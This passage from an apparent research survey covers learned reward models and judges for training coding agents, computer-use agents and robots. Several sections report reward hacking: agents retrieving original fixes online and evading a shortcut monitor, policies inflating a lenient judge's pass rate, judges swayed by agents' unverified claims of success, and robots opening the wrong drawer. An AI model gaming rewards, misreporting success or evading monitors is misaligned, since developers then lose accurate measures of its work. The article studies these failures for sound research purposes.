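SWE-RM's training labels came from tests, so it can learn mistakes that many tests share. If the tests in many repositories cover only the exact case in the bug report, patches that fix only that case get the label YES. The reward model can then learn to accept such patches, and do so even in repositories that have no tests.

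Shum and colleagues removed problems that no attempt had solved, because overly strict tests or vague instructions are often the cause. They expect the large and varied dataset to help the model learn despite the remaining noise. But the filter does not address tests that accept incorrect patches. The combined reward does not correct for overly strict tests either, because a correct patch that fails one gets a reward of at most 1, no more than the worst passing patch.

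A patch can also pass because the agent cheated. The Qwen Team trained a model on test results and used a monitor to look for shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online. On SWE-bench Verified, 41% of the trained model's attempts passed the tests but triggered the monitor, and 36% passed without triggering it. During training, the pass rate stayed high while the share of clean solutions fell sharply. When the team added a penalty for shortcuts, 65% of attempts passed cleanly and fewer than 1% passed with a detected shortcut. The team used the same monitor to apply the penalty and measure the result, so these figures would exclude any shortcuts that the policy had learned to keep the monitor from detecting.

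A reward model that processes the whole attempt has the information to detect such shortcuts, but training it on test results may lead it to reward them. In the Qwen Team's training data, attempts in which the agent retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. A reward model trained to predict passes would therefore tend to score those attempts higher. To make it score them lower, someone would have to label them as failures.

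### Later systems without tests

Two months before SWE-RM, *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) described an agent trained on the verdicts of a model that reasons about patches. The agent's training did not use the problems' tests. In *SWE-World* (2026), models simulated both the software environment and the test results. Reinforcement learning in this simulation raised a 32-billion-parameter agent's score on real problems from 52.0% to 55.0%.

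Zeng and colleagues ran the closest later test of a learned reward by itself. Their verifier, Dockerless, receives the bug report, a known correct patch and the new patch. It writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else might break, and sends an agent to search the repository for the answer to each. A final step turns the evidence into a score. Its AUC on attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the DeepSWE Verifier, which does not inspect the repository. Zeng and colleagues then trained the same starting policy with three rewards. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

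| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The more accurate verifier produced the better policy, as Shum and colleagues would predict, and its result was close to the one obtained with tests. However, training lasted only 50 steps and even the tests added little, so the choice of reward had little opportunity to affect the results. The policy trained with the weaker verifier did not improve or collapse, though a collapse might have appeared with longer training. In the run with tests, the agent also worked in fully prepared environments, so the reward was not the only difference.

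Dockerless still depends on test results for its own training. It also needs a correct patch for every problem it scores, so it does not help with problems that nobody has solved. It suits an old repository with a record of fixed bugs but no working tests.

Rewards based on written criteria have also produced better policies than rewards from tests. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), training with a rubric-based reward model raised the share of problems solved by 2.7 points over training on tests alone for a 4-billion-parameter policy, and by 2.4 points for a 30-billion-parameter one. Yao and colleagues had a strong model compare old successful and failed attempts at each training problem and write criteria for it. A judge then used the criteria to score only the first 40 steps of each new attempt. The trained policy solved 51.6% of evaluation problems, compared with 49.7% when tests supplied the reward.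 Using test rewards to train only the first 40 steps gave 49.8%, so the shorter training window does not explain the gain.

Yet when one attempt passed and another failed, the judge's scores agreed with the tests about which was better only 61% of the time. Shum and colleagues' reasoning implies that training on such scores should work poorly. Yao and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement reflects good early work that later steps wasted. The judge could also rank attempts that the tests scored equally. Each run used only 250 training problems, and training on tests soon stopped improving the policy. This gave the judge's finer-grained scores an advantage that a larger set of problems might remove.

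Yao and colleagues also tested SWE-RM on newer agents. When it chose among eight attempts by Nemotron 3 Ultra, the chosen attempts solved 61.6% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 58.6% for a random choice and 76.2% for a perfect one. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the figures were 67.6%, 64.5% and 78.6%. SWE-RM achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain over random choice. It was trained on attempts by older agents working with different software, and Yao and colleagues think this mismatch may explain part of the weak result.

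## Computer-use agents trained on a judge's verdict instead of a checking script

Unlike a coding agent, which produces a patch that can be tested, a computer-use agent looks at screenshots, clicks and types, and may change a setting, edit a slide or send a message. Benchmarks usually check such results with a script written for each task. Wan and colleagues trained some policies on these scripts' verdicts and others on the scores of their judge, SeekJudge. Their tasks already had scripts, so they could measure what changed when the judge supplied the reward.

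### What scripts cost and what they miss

Large developers still have the resources to use checking scripts. As recently as August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Team and XLang Lab trained the agent in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) on about 40,000 tasks with automatic checks. To make the checks possible, they built imitation web services whose internal state a program can set, read and reset. Using imitations also keeps the scripts from going out of date, as they can on live websites. The teams checked each script against reference outcomes and agents' attempts, and removed tasks that were ambiguous, impossible or poorly checked. The training ran on a cloud system with access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors.

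The agent solved 86.2% of OSWorld-Verified, a standard set of desktop tasks, compared with 73.3% for the general model Qwen3.7. Reinforcement learning on scripts was only part of its training, which also included many human demonstrations. In the last round of reinforcement learning, the score on held-out tasks rose from 0.734 to 0.770.

Few developers have such resources, and scripts also make mistakes. Wan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge about 1,000 attempts through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its verdicts differed from the scripts' on 71 attempts. A person who did not know which verdict came from which source agreed with GPT-5.5 on 48 of them. The scripts were therefore probably wrong on about 5% of all attempts, plus any on which GPT-5.5 made the same mistake.

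Checking scripts did worse on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web tasks with human verdicts. They accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that people considered successful, and 83.8% of the attempts they accepted were successful. A policy trained on such a script would get no reward for nearly half of its successful attempts.

### How SeekJudge scores an attempt

An attempt can produce dozens of screenshots, and the evidence that settles it may be one small detail in one of them. SeekJudge separates finding that screenshot from reading it. A single model with 9 billion parameters plays four roles, which Wan and colleagues call agents:

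- **Condense** compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed.
- **Ground** works out what each action hit, so that a click at coordinates 128, 453 becomes a click on a named button.
- **Seek** reads the resulting text timeline. It either gives its assessment or picks one screenshot and asks a question about it.
- **Analyze** sees only that screenshot and that question, and answers in text.

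Seek and Analyze can run for up to eight rounds. For example, if an agent filled in a spreadsheet and reported that it had saved the file, Seek could generate the question of whether the last screenshot shows unsaved changes. Condense and Ground run while the computer is still carrying out later actions, which cut the overhead during training from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction.

Seek then gives the attempt seven scores from 0 to 100:

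- how likely it is that the goal is impossible in this environment
- how ambiguous the instruction is
- how well the amount of exploration suited the task
- how much of the path was redundant
- how reliable the evidence of success is
- how reliable the evidence of failure is
- how much of the goal the agent completed

A small regression model combines the scores into one number, S, between 0 and 1. For reinforcement learning it leaves out impossibility and ambiguity, because these describe the task and are the same for every attempt at it. Seek also assigns each step to one of nine classes with fixed values. Completing part of the goal is worth +0.15, an ordinary correct step 0 and a detour −0.05. A harmful wrong action or a false claim of completion is worth −0.15. The reward for the whole attempt is

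R = S + 2 × (average step value)

Suppose two attempts of ten steps each have S = 0.80, and each completes two parts of the goal. In the first, the other eight steps are ordinary, so the average step value is 0.03 and R is 0.86. In the second, four of those eight are detours, so the average is 0.01 and R is 0.82. The step term can add or subtract at most 0.30, so it mostly separates attempts with similar values of S. Because the term uses an average, an agent does not get a higher reward just by taking more steps.

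The judge's standard of success comes mainly from other models. Wan and colleagues had a person score about 20 attempts and used the scored attempts to refine the instructions for judging. Larger models from DeepSeek and Google then judged about 11,000 attempts using those instructions, and the 9-billion-parameter judge learned to imitate their verdicts.

### Policies trained on the judge and on scripts

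Wan and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on three groups of OSWorld tasks: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and operating-system tasks (OS). They trained two base models with GRPO for 75 steps, with a separate policy for each group and no KL penalty. They compared SeekJudge with checking scripts and two earlier judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. CUAJudge identifies the key requirements and screenshots, then judges whether the attempt met each requirement. OS-Themis divides the judging among several agents that share a growing record of the attempt.

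The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over evaluations at five points during training.

| Base model | Tasks | Scripts | SeekJudge | CUAJudge | OS-Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Chrome | 12.8 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 10.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Impress | 30.4 | 38.8 | 33.5 | 32.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OS | 25.6 | 28.9 | 26.1 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Chrome | 14.5 | 20.6 | 14.2 | 11.0 |
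| Qwen3-VL-8B | Impress | 49.3 | 50.1 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | OS | 26.7 | 24.2 | 20.6 | 25.0 |
| Average | | 26.5 | 29.8 | 24.8 | 24.1 |

Policies trained on SeekJudge's verdicts scored 3.3 points higher on average than those trained on checking scripts. With Qwen3-VL-8B, though, they did worse on the OS tasks and nearly the same on Impress.

The standard error of the average difference is 1.15 points. Scores from repeated runs with the same reward had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Dividing by the square root of six, for the six comparisons, gives 1.15. This standard error accounts for random variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks. There were only 58 test tasks, 23 each for Chrome and Impress and 12 for OS, so 3.3 points amounts to about two tasks. The 2.0-point estimate comes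 from three pairs of repeated runs.

Scripts also measured success on the test tasks. This should have favoured the policies trained on scripts, which makes SeekJudge's lead more impressive. But the test could not detect correct work that the scripts reject, or faulty work that both the scripts and SeekJudge accept.

The policies trained on scripts scored 7 to 8 points higher on the training tasks but lower on the test tasks. With only 12 to 24 training tasks in each group, they may have overfit. SeekJudge's finer grading could also explain its lead, because a script gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. Wan and colleagues tested this with UI-TARS on Impress. When they reduced SeekJudge's score to pass or fail, test success was 35.9%, compared with 30.4% for scripts. The graded score S alone gave 33.6%, and adding the step term gave 38.8%. The results for pass or fail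 and for S alone are too close to separate in single runs, so this experiment does not show that grading helped.

Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step its own reward, equal to the attempt's total plus twice the step's value. A wrong click in a successful attempt would then earn less than the good steps around it. The change in test success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points, with both extremes on the OS tasks, where a single task accounts for more than 8 points. On average, UI-TARS lost 3.4 points and Qwen3-VL-8B stayed within 0.3 points of its earlier result.

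The lack of a consistent gain is probably partly because SeekJudge is poor at judging single steps. On a benchmark with human labels for every step, it found only 33% of the wrong steps, and fewer than half of the steps it marked as wrong were actually wrong. Averaging its judgments over an attempt cancels some of these mistakes, but rewarding each step separately trains the agent on all of them.

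### The judge's pass rate and the script's

During training, Wan and colleagues recorded both the judge's and the script's verdict on every attempt. If a policy learns behaviour that only the judge accepts, the judge's pass rate rises faster than the script's. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B in percentage points, averaged over the three groups of tasks.

| Training reward | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in script's pass rate | Judge's rate minus script's, start → end |
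|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 → +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 → +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 → −13.9 |

During training on CUAJudge's verdicts, the share of attempts the judge accepted rose by 30 percentage points, but the share that passed the checking scripts rose by only 5. The judge itself did not change. At the start of training it accepted fewer attempts than the scripts did, so a test at that point would have found it too strict. By the end it accepted far more, and at least 17.7% of all attempts passed the judge but failed the scripts.

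The scripts may have wrongly rejected some of these attempts. If they err about as often as in the blind re-check, such mistakes could explain the 4.2 unconfirmed points under SeekJudge, but hardly the 25 under CUAJudge. Test success under CUAJudge also ended lower than it was after 15 training steps, as would be expected from reward hacking.

A judge with a small gap can still be a poor reward. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, 2.9 points, but the policies trained on it had the lowest average test success. It rejected many attempts that the scripts accepted, so training reinforced too few of the policy's successful attempts.

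Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), who developed CUAJudge, had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*. They first compared the judge with scripts on 1,444 attempts by four existing agents, and the two agreed 87.5% of the time. People then checked 288 attempts from three rounds of training and agreed with the judge on 93.7% of them. Of the attempts the judge accepted, 98.0%, 89.1% and 95.8% were real successes in the three rounds. They inferred that CUAJudge avoids shortcuts that a policy could exploit.

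The difference probably lies in the training tasks. Xue and colleagues used a language model to write 256 new tasks for each application in every round, whereas Wan and colleagues reused the same 12 to 24 tasks throughout. Repeating a few tasks gives a policy more chances to find what the judge will wrongly accept. Xue and colleagues saw a similar decline when they kept the tasks fixed. Success on Impress tasks, as measured by scripts, fell from 34.2% after the first round to 32.6% after the third, compared with 40.7% when the tasks changed. They attribute the decline to overfitting, but learning to satisfy the judge on familiar tasks would produce the same decline. Their check also covered only 16 attempts per application in each round, so it could have missed an exploit confined to one application.

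The pass rates could be compared only because every task had a checking script. Developers need a judge most on tasks that have no script, where they would see only the judge's pass rate. CUAJudge would then appear to have taught the policy twice as much as SeekJudge. Statistical corrections for a judge's errors don't remove the problem, because someone has to measure the error rates against trusted labels. Without scripts, developers can pay people to check samples throughout training, as Xue and colleagues did.

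### Where the judge's own training signal came from

A judge may replace the script in policy training but still depend on scripts for its own training, as SWE-RM depended on tests. The regression model that produces SeekJudge's S is a small example. Wan and colleagues fitted it to about 1,000 attempts by untrained policies, which the scripts had labelled. The model has only five inputs and a very simple structure, so it could hardly memorise individual tasks, but it learned how to weigh the evidence from the scripts' verdicts. Scripts also measured the final results.

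To see how much this mattered, they trained UI-TARS on Impress again with a regression model fitted to public benchmarks instead. Test success was 36.5%, compared with 38.8% for the original version and 30.4% for scripts. Most of the advantage over scripts therefore remained, though this was only one run, in the setting where SeekJudge's lead was largest. One of the public benchmarks also takes its labels from scripts, so this version was not completely independent of them.

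Scripts had a much larger part in the training of another reward model that seemed to outperform them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, trained a policy and a reward model together on OSWorld tasks. The reward model evaluated each step three times, giving +1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one. The policy's reward for the step was

R = script's verdict on the attempt (+1 or −1) + average of the three evaluations

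Each evaluation then received a reward of R multiplied by its own value. For example, if the script rejected the attempt and the evaluations were +1, +1 and −1, R is −1 + 1/3 = −2/3. The two favourable evaluations receive −2/3 and the unfavourable one receives +2/3, so the reward model learns to rate that step unfavourably more often.

The average evaluation lies between −1 and +1, so it can cancel the script's verdict but not reverse it. Whenever the three evaluations differ, training favours those that match the script's verdict, even if the step was good and the attempt failed later. The scripts therefore supervised the reward model throughout.

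Wang and colleagues then trained a policy using only the finished reward model, and its learning curve rose above that of a policy trained on script verdicts. They describe this as better than supervision from human-labelled outcomes, but those labels are the verdicts of scripts written by people. The experiment shows that a reward model can replace scripts after learning from them, but not that anyone could have built the reward model without them.

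The result also does not mean that the reward model was more accurate than the scripts. Even the best version's step scores correctly predicted an attempt's outcome only 60.4% of the time. Yao and colleagues found a similar figure, 61% agreement with tests, for a judge that was also used successfully to train a coding agent. The reward model's advantage may come from scoring every step, while a script gives one verdict per attempt.

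Updating the reward model during training made little difference to the policy when scripts supplied part of the reward. On types of tasks not used in training, the success rate rose from 16.1% to 19.8% with a fixed reward model and to 20.0% with an updated one. The rate reached 21.3% when Wang and colleagues also adjusted the difficulty of the training tasks.

A reward model can also learn from labels that contain no information about success. In *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining*, Hao and Li (2026) wanted to extract reusable routines, or skills, from recordings of computer use. They trained a language model to plan tasks as sequences of these skills. The recordings came from an artificial dataset of office work in which each task is labeled with a sequence of skills.

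Hao and Li trained the reward model to prefer each annotated sequence over corrupted copies in which they had swapped, replaced, deleted or added skills. A plan that carries out two independent steps in the opposite order would therefore score lower, even if it would work just as well. They call the reward a proxy for similarity to the annotated workflow and say that it does not estimate task success.

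Training raised the share of steps at which the policy named the annotated skill only from 18.5% to 20.5% on the source dataset. Always naming the most common skill would have scored 34.9%. The policy's score fell from 55.8% to 44.2% on WebArena and barely changed on BrowseComp+, from 43.5% to 43.3%. These figures don't measure whether a plan would have completed its task, and the policy never operated a computer during training. Hao and Li treat the result as a failure of the whole method because they ran no experiment that isolated the reward model.

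### How accurate judges of long attempts are

The broadest test of such judges is *OSReward*, which covers 27 models and 1,019 attempts on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8 (released in May 2026), was right on 89.7% of attempts. On a harder set of 284 attempts, mostly ones the labellers had disagreed on, it was right 69.7% of the time, and the average judge was right 52% of the time. Always answering "failure" would have been about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 on this set, because about 70% of the attempts had failed.

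In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. Small open models were the most lenient. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted more than half of the failures in the full set and nearly all in the hard set. The hard set may be the better guide for training, because a policy that learns to satisfy a judge will produce more of the failures that the judge misses.

People also find some of these attempts hard to judge. Wan and colleagues built a benchmark of 278 attempts whose outcome is unclear from the screenshots. An independent expert who saw the same evidence as the judges matched the final labels on 80.9% of the attempts. The expert's F1 score, which is high only if a judge accepts most of the successes and few of the failures, was 82.2, compared with 77.9 for GPT-5.5 working through Codex and 74.2 for SeekJudge.

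The most accurate judges are expensive to use as a reward. *OSReward* estimates that a modest training run of 200 updates needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost roughly $2,300 from GPT-5.5, $4,000 from Claude Opus 4.8, and $68 from the benchmark's own small judge, OS-Shepherd-9B. The researchers trained OS-Shepherd-9B on nearly 100,000 judgments on which several strong models agreed, then gave it extra training on failures that look like successes. On the hard set, it recognised 57.6% of the failures, up from 14.1% before training. Because its labels came from models, it may also have learned mistakes that the strong models share. These shared mistakes also limit the benefit of combining judges, and a majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge.

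These tests measure how well a judge can tell whether a single attempt succeeded, but GRPO relies on comparisons between attempts at the same task. Plan-RewardBench, introduced in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), comes closer to this by having a judge choose the better of two attempts at the same task by agents that call software tools. The researchers ran two different agent programs on the tasks to collect realistic successes and failures. However, depending on the type of task, the better attempt may be the one with the better plan, the better recovery from an error or the more appropriate refusal. A judge could therefore do well on the benchmark without reliably recognising success.

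### What judges base their verdicts on

*OSReward* also tested which parts of the record affect a verdict. The standard test showed each judge the last five screenshots along with the agent's written reasoning and actions. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no consistent trend. Removing the reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of verdicts.

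Judges therefore relied heavily on text, and much of that text came from the agent they were judging. This helps explain why they accepted so many failed attempts that ended with a claim of success. A policy could also exploit this weakness, since changing what it writes is easier than completing the task. *OSReward* did not train policies against these judges, so it does not show how quickly a policy would learn to do this.

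Giving a judge more screenshots can make it less accurate when the verdict depends on a detail in one of them. Wan and colleagues took 123 attempts that a person or model could judge from a single screenshot. They gave that screenshot, along with others from the same attempt, to CUAJudge running on Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads all the images at once. As the number of images grew, the judge's F1 fell from 68 to 61. Its precision fell from 56% to 45%, while its recall rose slightly. Adding the same amount of meaningless visual noise instead did not lower F1, so the length of the input was not the cause.

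The other screenshots seem to have distracted the judge from the decisive one. This led it to accept more failures, probably because most screenshots of a failed attempt show ordinary progress. If the judge misses the one that shows an unsaved file or a wrong setting, the attempt looks successful. The results in *OSReward* do not contradict this, because those judges had the full text history and the test did not guarantee that the decisive screenshot was among the images.

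SeekJudge reduces both problems by building its timeline from screenshots and actions and examining at most two images at a time. Its instructions also state that an agent's unverified claim is not evidence of success.

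## Physical robots trained on scores from video

A script can check a computer task by reading the file or setting that the agent was supposed to change, and in a simulator, a program can look up the position of every object. A physical robot's sensors report its joint positions and its cameras record images, but no reading directly shows whether a mug is in the sink. Developers therefore usually have people label each attempt, or they write a reward formula for each task and tune it by trial and error. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to score attempts from video.

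Someone has to watch the robot, label each attempt and put the objects back afterwards. This labour limits how much experience a robot can collect. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 50 real attempts per type of task in each round of training, while a simulated training run can use thousands. A learned score removes the labelling but not the resetting, so developers can't make up for a poor scorer by running many more attempts.

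### Failed examples made from successful ones

A reward model's training data must include failures, but large collections of robot recordings consist almost entirely of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues started from one such collection, Open X-Embodiment, which has about a million demonstrations by 22 types of robot. They created failures in two ways without recording any new video.

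One way was to change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and no progress if it was to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned alternative instructions, a smaller language model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini rejected any whose score did not fit the video. The other way was to end a successful video before the robot finished the task. The researchers also added real failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot attempts scored by people.

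Every example has a score on RoboReward's scale of 1 to 5, where a 2 means a small but insufficient change and a 3 means good progress that misses a major requirement. The researchers chose this scale after a test in simulation. Reward models that predicted progress trained policies almost as well as the true reward did, while a model that predicted only success or failure did much worse. Five levels worked as well as a continuous scale and are easier for people to label consistently.

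Lee and colleagues trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 examples. When the smaller model was trained without the artificial failures, its predictions on the full benchmark were off by an average of 1.45 points instead of 0.85, but its error on RoboArena attempts alone stayed at about 0.8.

### The benchmark

The benchmark has 2,831 examples, each checked by a person. The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for reasoning about robots, came eleventh of 22 models with an error of 0.91. Accuracy also varied widely between robots. RoboReward's error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.39 on a set in which two arms handled towels.

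The overall ranking is probably biased toward RoboReward and GPT-5 mini, because GPT-5 mini helped produce many of the labels, and the people who checked them saw its reasoning and could only accept or reject each example. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, RoboReward still came first, but training reduced the underlying model's error only from 0.85 to 0.77.

Newer models still often misjudge progress. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that this successor to the Google model placed 57.4% of video frames in the correct fifth of a task, better than the other models they tested. This figure is for single frames, so it is not comparable with RoboReward's errors on whole attempts.

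### Training a robot arm on the scores

Lee and colleagues then trained a physical robot arm on two tasks that RoboReward had not seen: moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer. The policy produces movements by refining random noise, and reinforcement learning adjusted which noise it started from. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts. The researchers compared three sources of reward and tested each policy in 20 trials.

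| Reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person (success or failure) | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The robot clearly learned more from RoboReward's rewards than from the Google model's. The gap between RoboReward and human rewards is less certain, because it amounts to five trials on the first task and two on the second.

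In simulation, more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers conclude that accuracy on recorded attempts is a good guide to how useful a reward model will be. That may hold when comparing weak models with strong ones, but a model with high average accuracy can still make an error that a policy will learn to exploit.

### What wrong scores would teach

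Lee and colleagues describe three scoring mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one attempt, the robot missed the drawer's handle and left the drawer closed, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot pulled the drawer open, but the model gave the attempt 2. A policy trained on these two scores alone would learn to leave the drawer closed.

In the third attempt, the robot held the toy monkey above the towel without clearly putting it down, and the model gave the attempt a score of 5. A proper placement could not score higher, so letting go would not increase the reward. Training could even discourage letting go, because the toy might roll off the towel.

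When the researchers also asked the model to describe the videos, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, which had not happened. Its description of the successful attempt ended before the drawer opened, and its description of the monkey included a placement that the video did not clearly show. The model seems to have assumed from partial evidence that the task went as such tasks usually do. A person would easily notice these mistakes, unlike the 2017 case in which a simulated hand fooled evaluators by exploiting a misleading camera angle.

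Lee and colleagues do not report how often each mistake occurred or how the trained policies failed, so the examples cannot explain the results in the table. Other experiments show more directly that policies exploit such errors. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* describes a policy trained to assemble a nut using scores from a general vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

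In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) report the same problem with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as scorers. They trained their own model to estimate progress at each moment, on videos that included setbacks. In simulation, they added random actions to demonstrations. For real recordings, they played some segments backwards, so the robot appeared to undo its work. With this model as the only reward, robots that started with random movements learned 24 of 40 tasks, mostly in simulation. With each of the other scorers, the robots learned fewer than 10.

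### The right action on the wrong object

This kind of exploitation can occur even when the success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, another general video model. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed the task and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on RoboReward's scores raised the two rates by 5.9 and 11.6 points.

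The researchers then tested policies from the Robometer experiment on a physical robot, with 120 trials for each row.

| Training reward | Opened the requested drawer | Opened a different drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion, from the simulator | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the starting policy's failures achieved little and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer scored far above the average attempt, so training reinforced it along with success. Robometer had an AUC of 0.85 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.54 for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures. RoboReward's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.95 for both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

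Training on altered instructions should have made RoboReward's scores depend on which object the instruction named. It did not, possibly because the instructions for near misses had to keep the same target object. The training data may therefore have included few examples of a robot performing the right action on a neighbouring drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples.

They also propose a check before training, in which someone sorts a few hundred of the starting policy's attempts by outcome and compares the scores. If the policy could open the wrong drawer in place of any other outcome, the warning sign is that wrong-drawer attempts score above the overall average. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, although two were made after training. In simulation, the researchers could also fix the reward by returning every object that the instruction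 did not name to its original position, then rendering and scoring the video again. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in only 10.8% of the physical trials, with about the same success rate as before.

### Accepting only confident verdicts

Guo and colleagues tried to reduce false positives by requiring more confidence from the scorer. Their method, VLAW, uses a world model, which generates video of what would probably happen if the robot took a given series of actions. The policy can therefore practise without anyone resetting the objects. In each round, the researchers collected 50 real attempts per type of task and generated 500 simulated ones.

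They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on human success labels for the real attempts, then used it to judge the imagined ones. Its yes-or-no answers labeled too many failed attempts as successes, so they accepted an attempt only if the model assigned "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared both rules with human labels on 40 attempts.

| Human label | Yes-or-no answer: accepted | Yes-or-no answer: rejected | Above 0.8: accepted | Above 0.8: rejected |
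|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The stricter rule barely reduced the total number of mistakes, from 15 to 14. False positives fell from 8 to 2, so 83% of the accepted attempts were real successes, up from 65%. But the rule also rejected 12 of the 22 successes, up from 7.

This trade-off suits VLAW because its policy learns only by imitating accepted attempts. A missed success is left out of the training data, and the world model can easily generate more attempts. GRPO would usually discourage the policy from repeating the missed success.

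The share of false successes also depends on how good the policy is. The starting policy succeeded in only 22% of attempts at drawing a circle. If the error rates from the 40 attempts also applied to that task, about 46% of the accepted attempts would still be failures. However, only 18 of those 40 attempts were failures, so the true false positive rate could be from about 1% to 35%.

After two rounds, the physical robot's average success rate had risen from 46.0% to 86.8% across five types of task, with 50 trials each. Training on real successes alone raised it to 75.2%, so the imagined attempts helped. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy without the threshold, so its contribution is unknown. Part of the gain came from a more realistic world model. The world model showed 11 of 20 failed interactions as successes when trained only on demonstrations, but only one after training on the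 robot's own attempts.

Setting a threshold on the predicted probability of success excludes doubtful cases, but it can't exclude failures that receive high scores. Robometer's standard training method, for example, counts an attempt as successful when this probability exceeds 0.6. In one of Luo and colleagues' experiments, 89% of attempts on the wrong drawer exceeded this threshold, compared with 73% of real successes.

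### Scoring each moment by the chance of success

VLAW gives a single reward for the whole attempt. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the moments within an attempt. Its reward model, eVTA0, estimates the probability that the attempt will succeed, given what has happened so far. The model learns from the final outcomes of the policy's own successful and failed attempts, so nobody has to label individual moments.

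Let p(t) be the probability of success at moment t. Two rules define it:

p(end) = 1 if the attempt succeeded, and 0 if it failed

p(t) = the average of p(t + 1) over everything that may happen next

Suppose a robot has to put a carrot on a plate. When it closes its fingers around the carrot, it gets a firm grip half the time and a loose grip half the time. It then succeeds in 90% of attempts with a firm grip and 30% of those with a loose one. The probability of success, p(t), is therefore 0.9 or 0.3 once the robot has lifted the carrot, depending on its grip. When its fingers first close, p(t) is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The policy's reward at each moment is p(t) − 1.

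| Moment | Firm grip, succeeds: p | Reward | Loose grip, fails: p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers close | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Carrot lifted | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Both attempts get the same reward when the fingers close, and their rewards differ only once the grip affects what happens. Subtracting 1 from p(t) discourages delay. If the reward were just p(t), a robot that held the carrot above the plate would gain 0.9 at every moment. With the subtraction, it loses 0.1 each moment it waits.

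In practice, a network estimates these averages from the last few camera images. At the end of an attempt, it learns to match the real outcome. At every earlier moment, it learns to match the prediction that a slightly older copy of itself makes at the next moment. Labelling every moment with the final outcome would also give the right probabilities on average, but with more noise. In the example, the training targets for the first moment would be 0 or 1 (variance 0.24) instead of 0.3 or 0.9 (variance 0.09).

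Wu and colleagues also raise the final target above 0 for failed attempts that resemble successful ones, since some attempts fail only because they run out of time. But an attempt that ends with a toy hovering above a towel may also resemble a success, so this adjustment could bring back some of the false rewards that unadjusted outcome labels would prevent. The adjustment also means that the score is no longer strictly a probability of success.

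### Results with eVTA0

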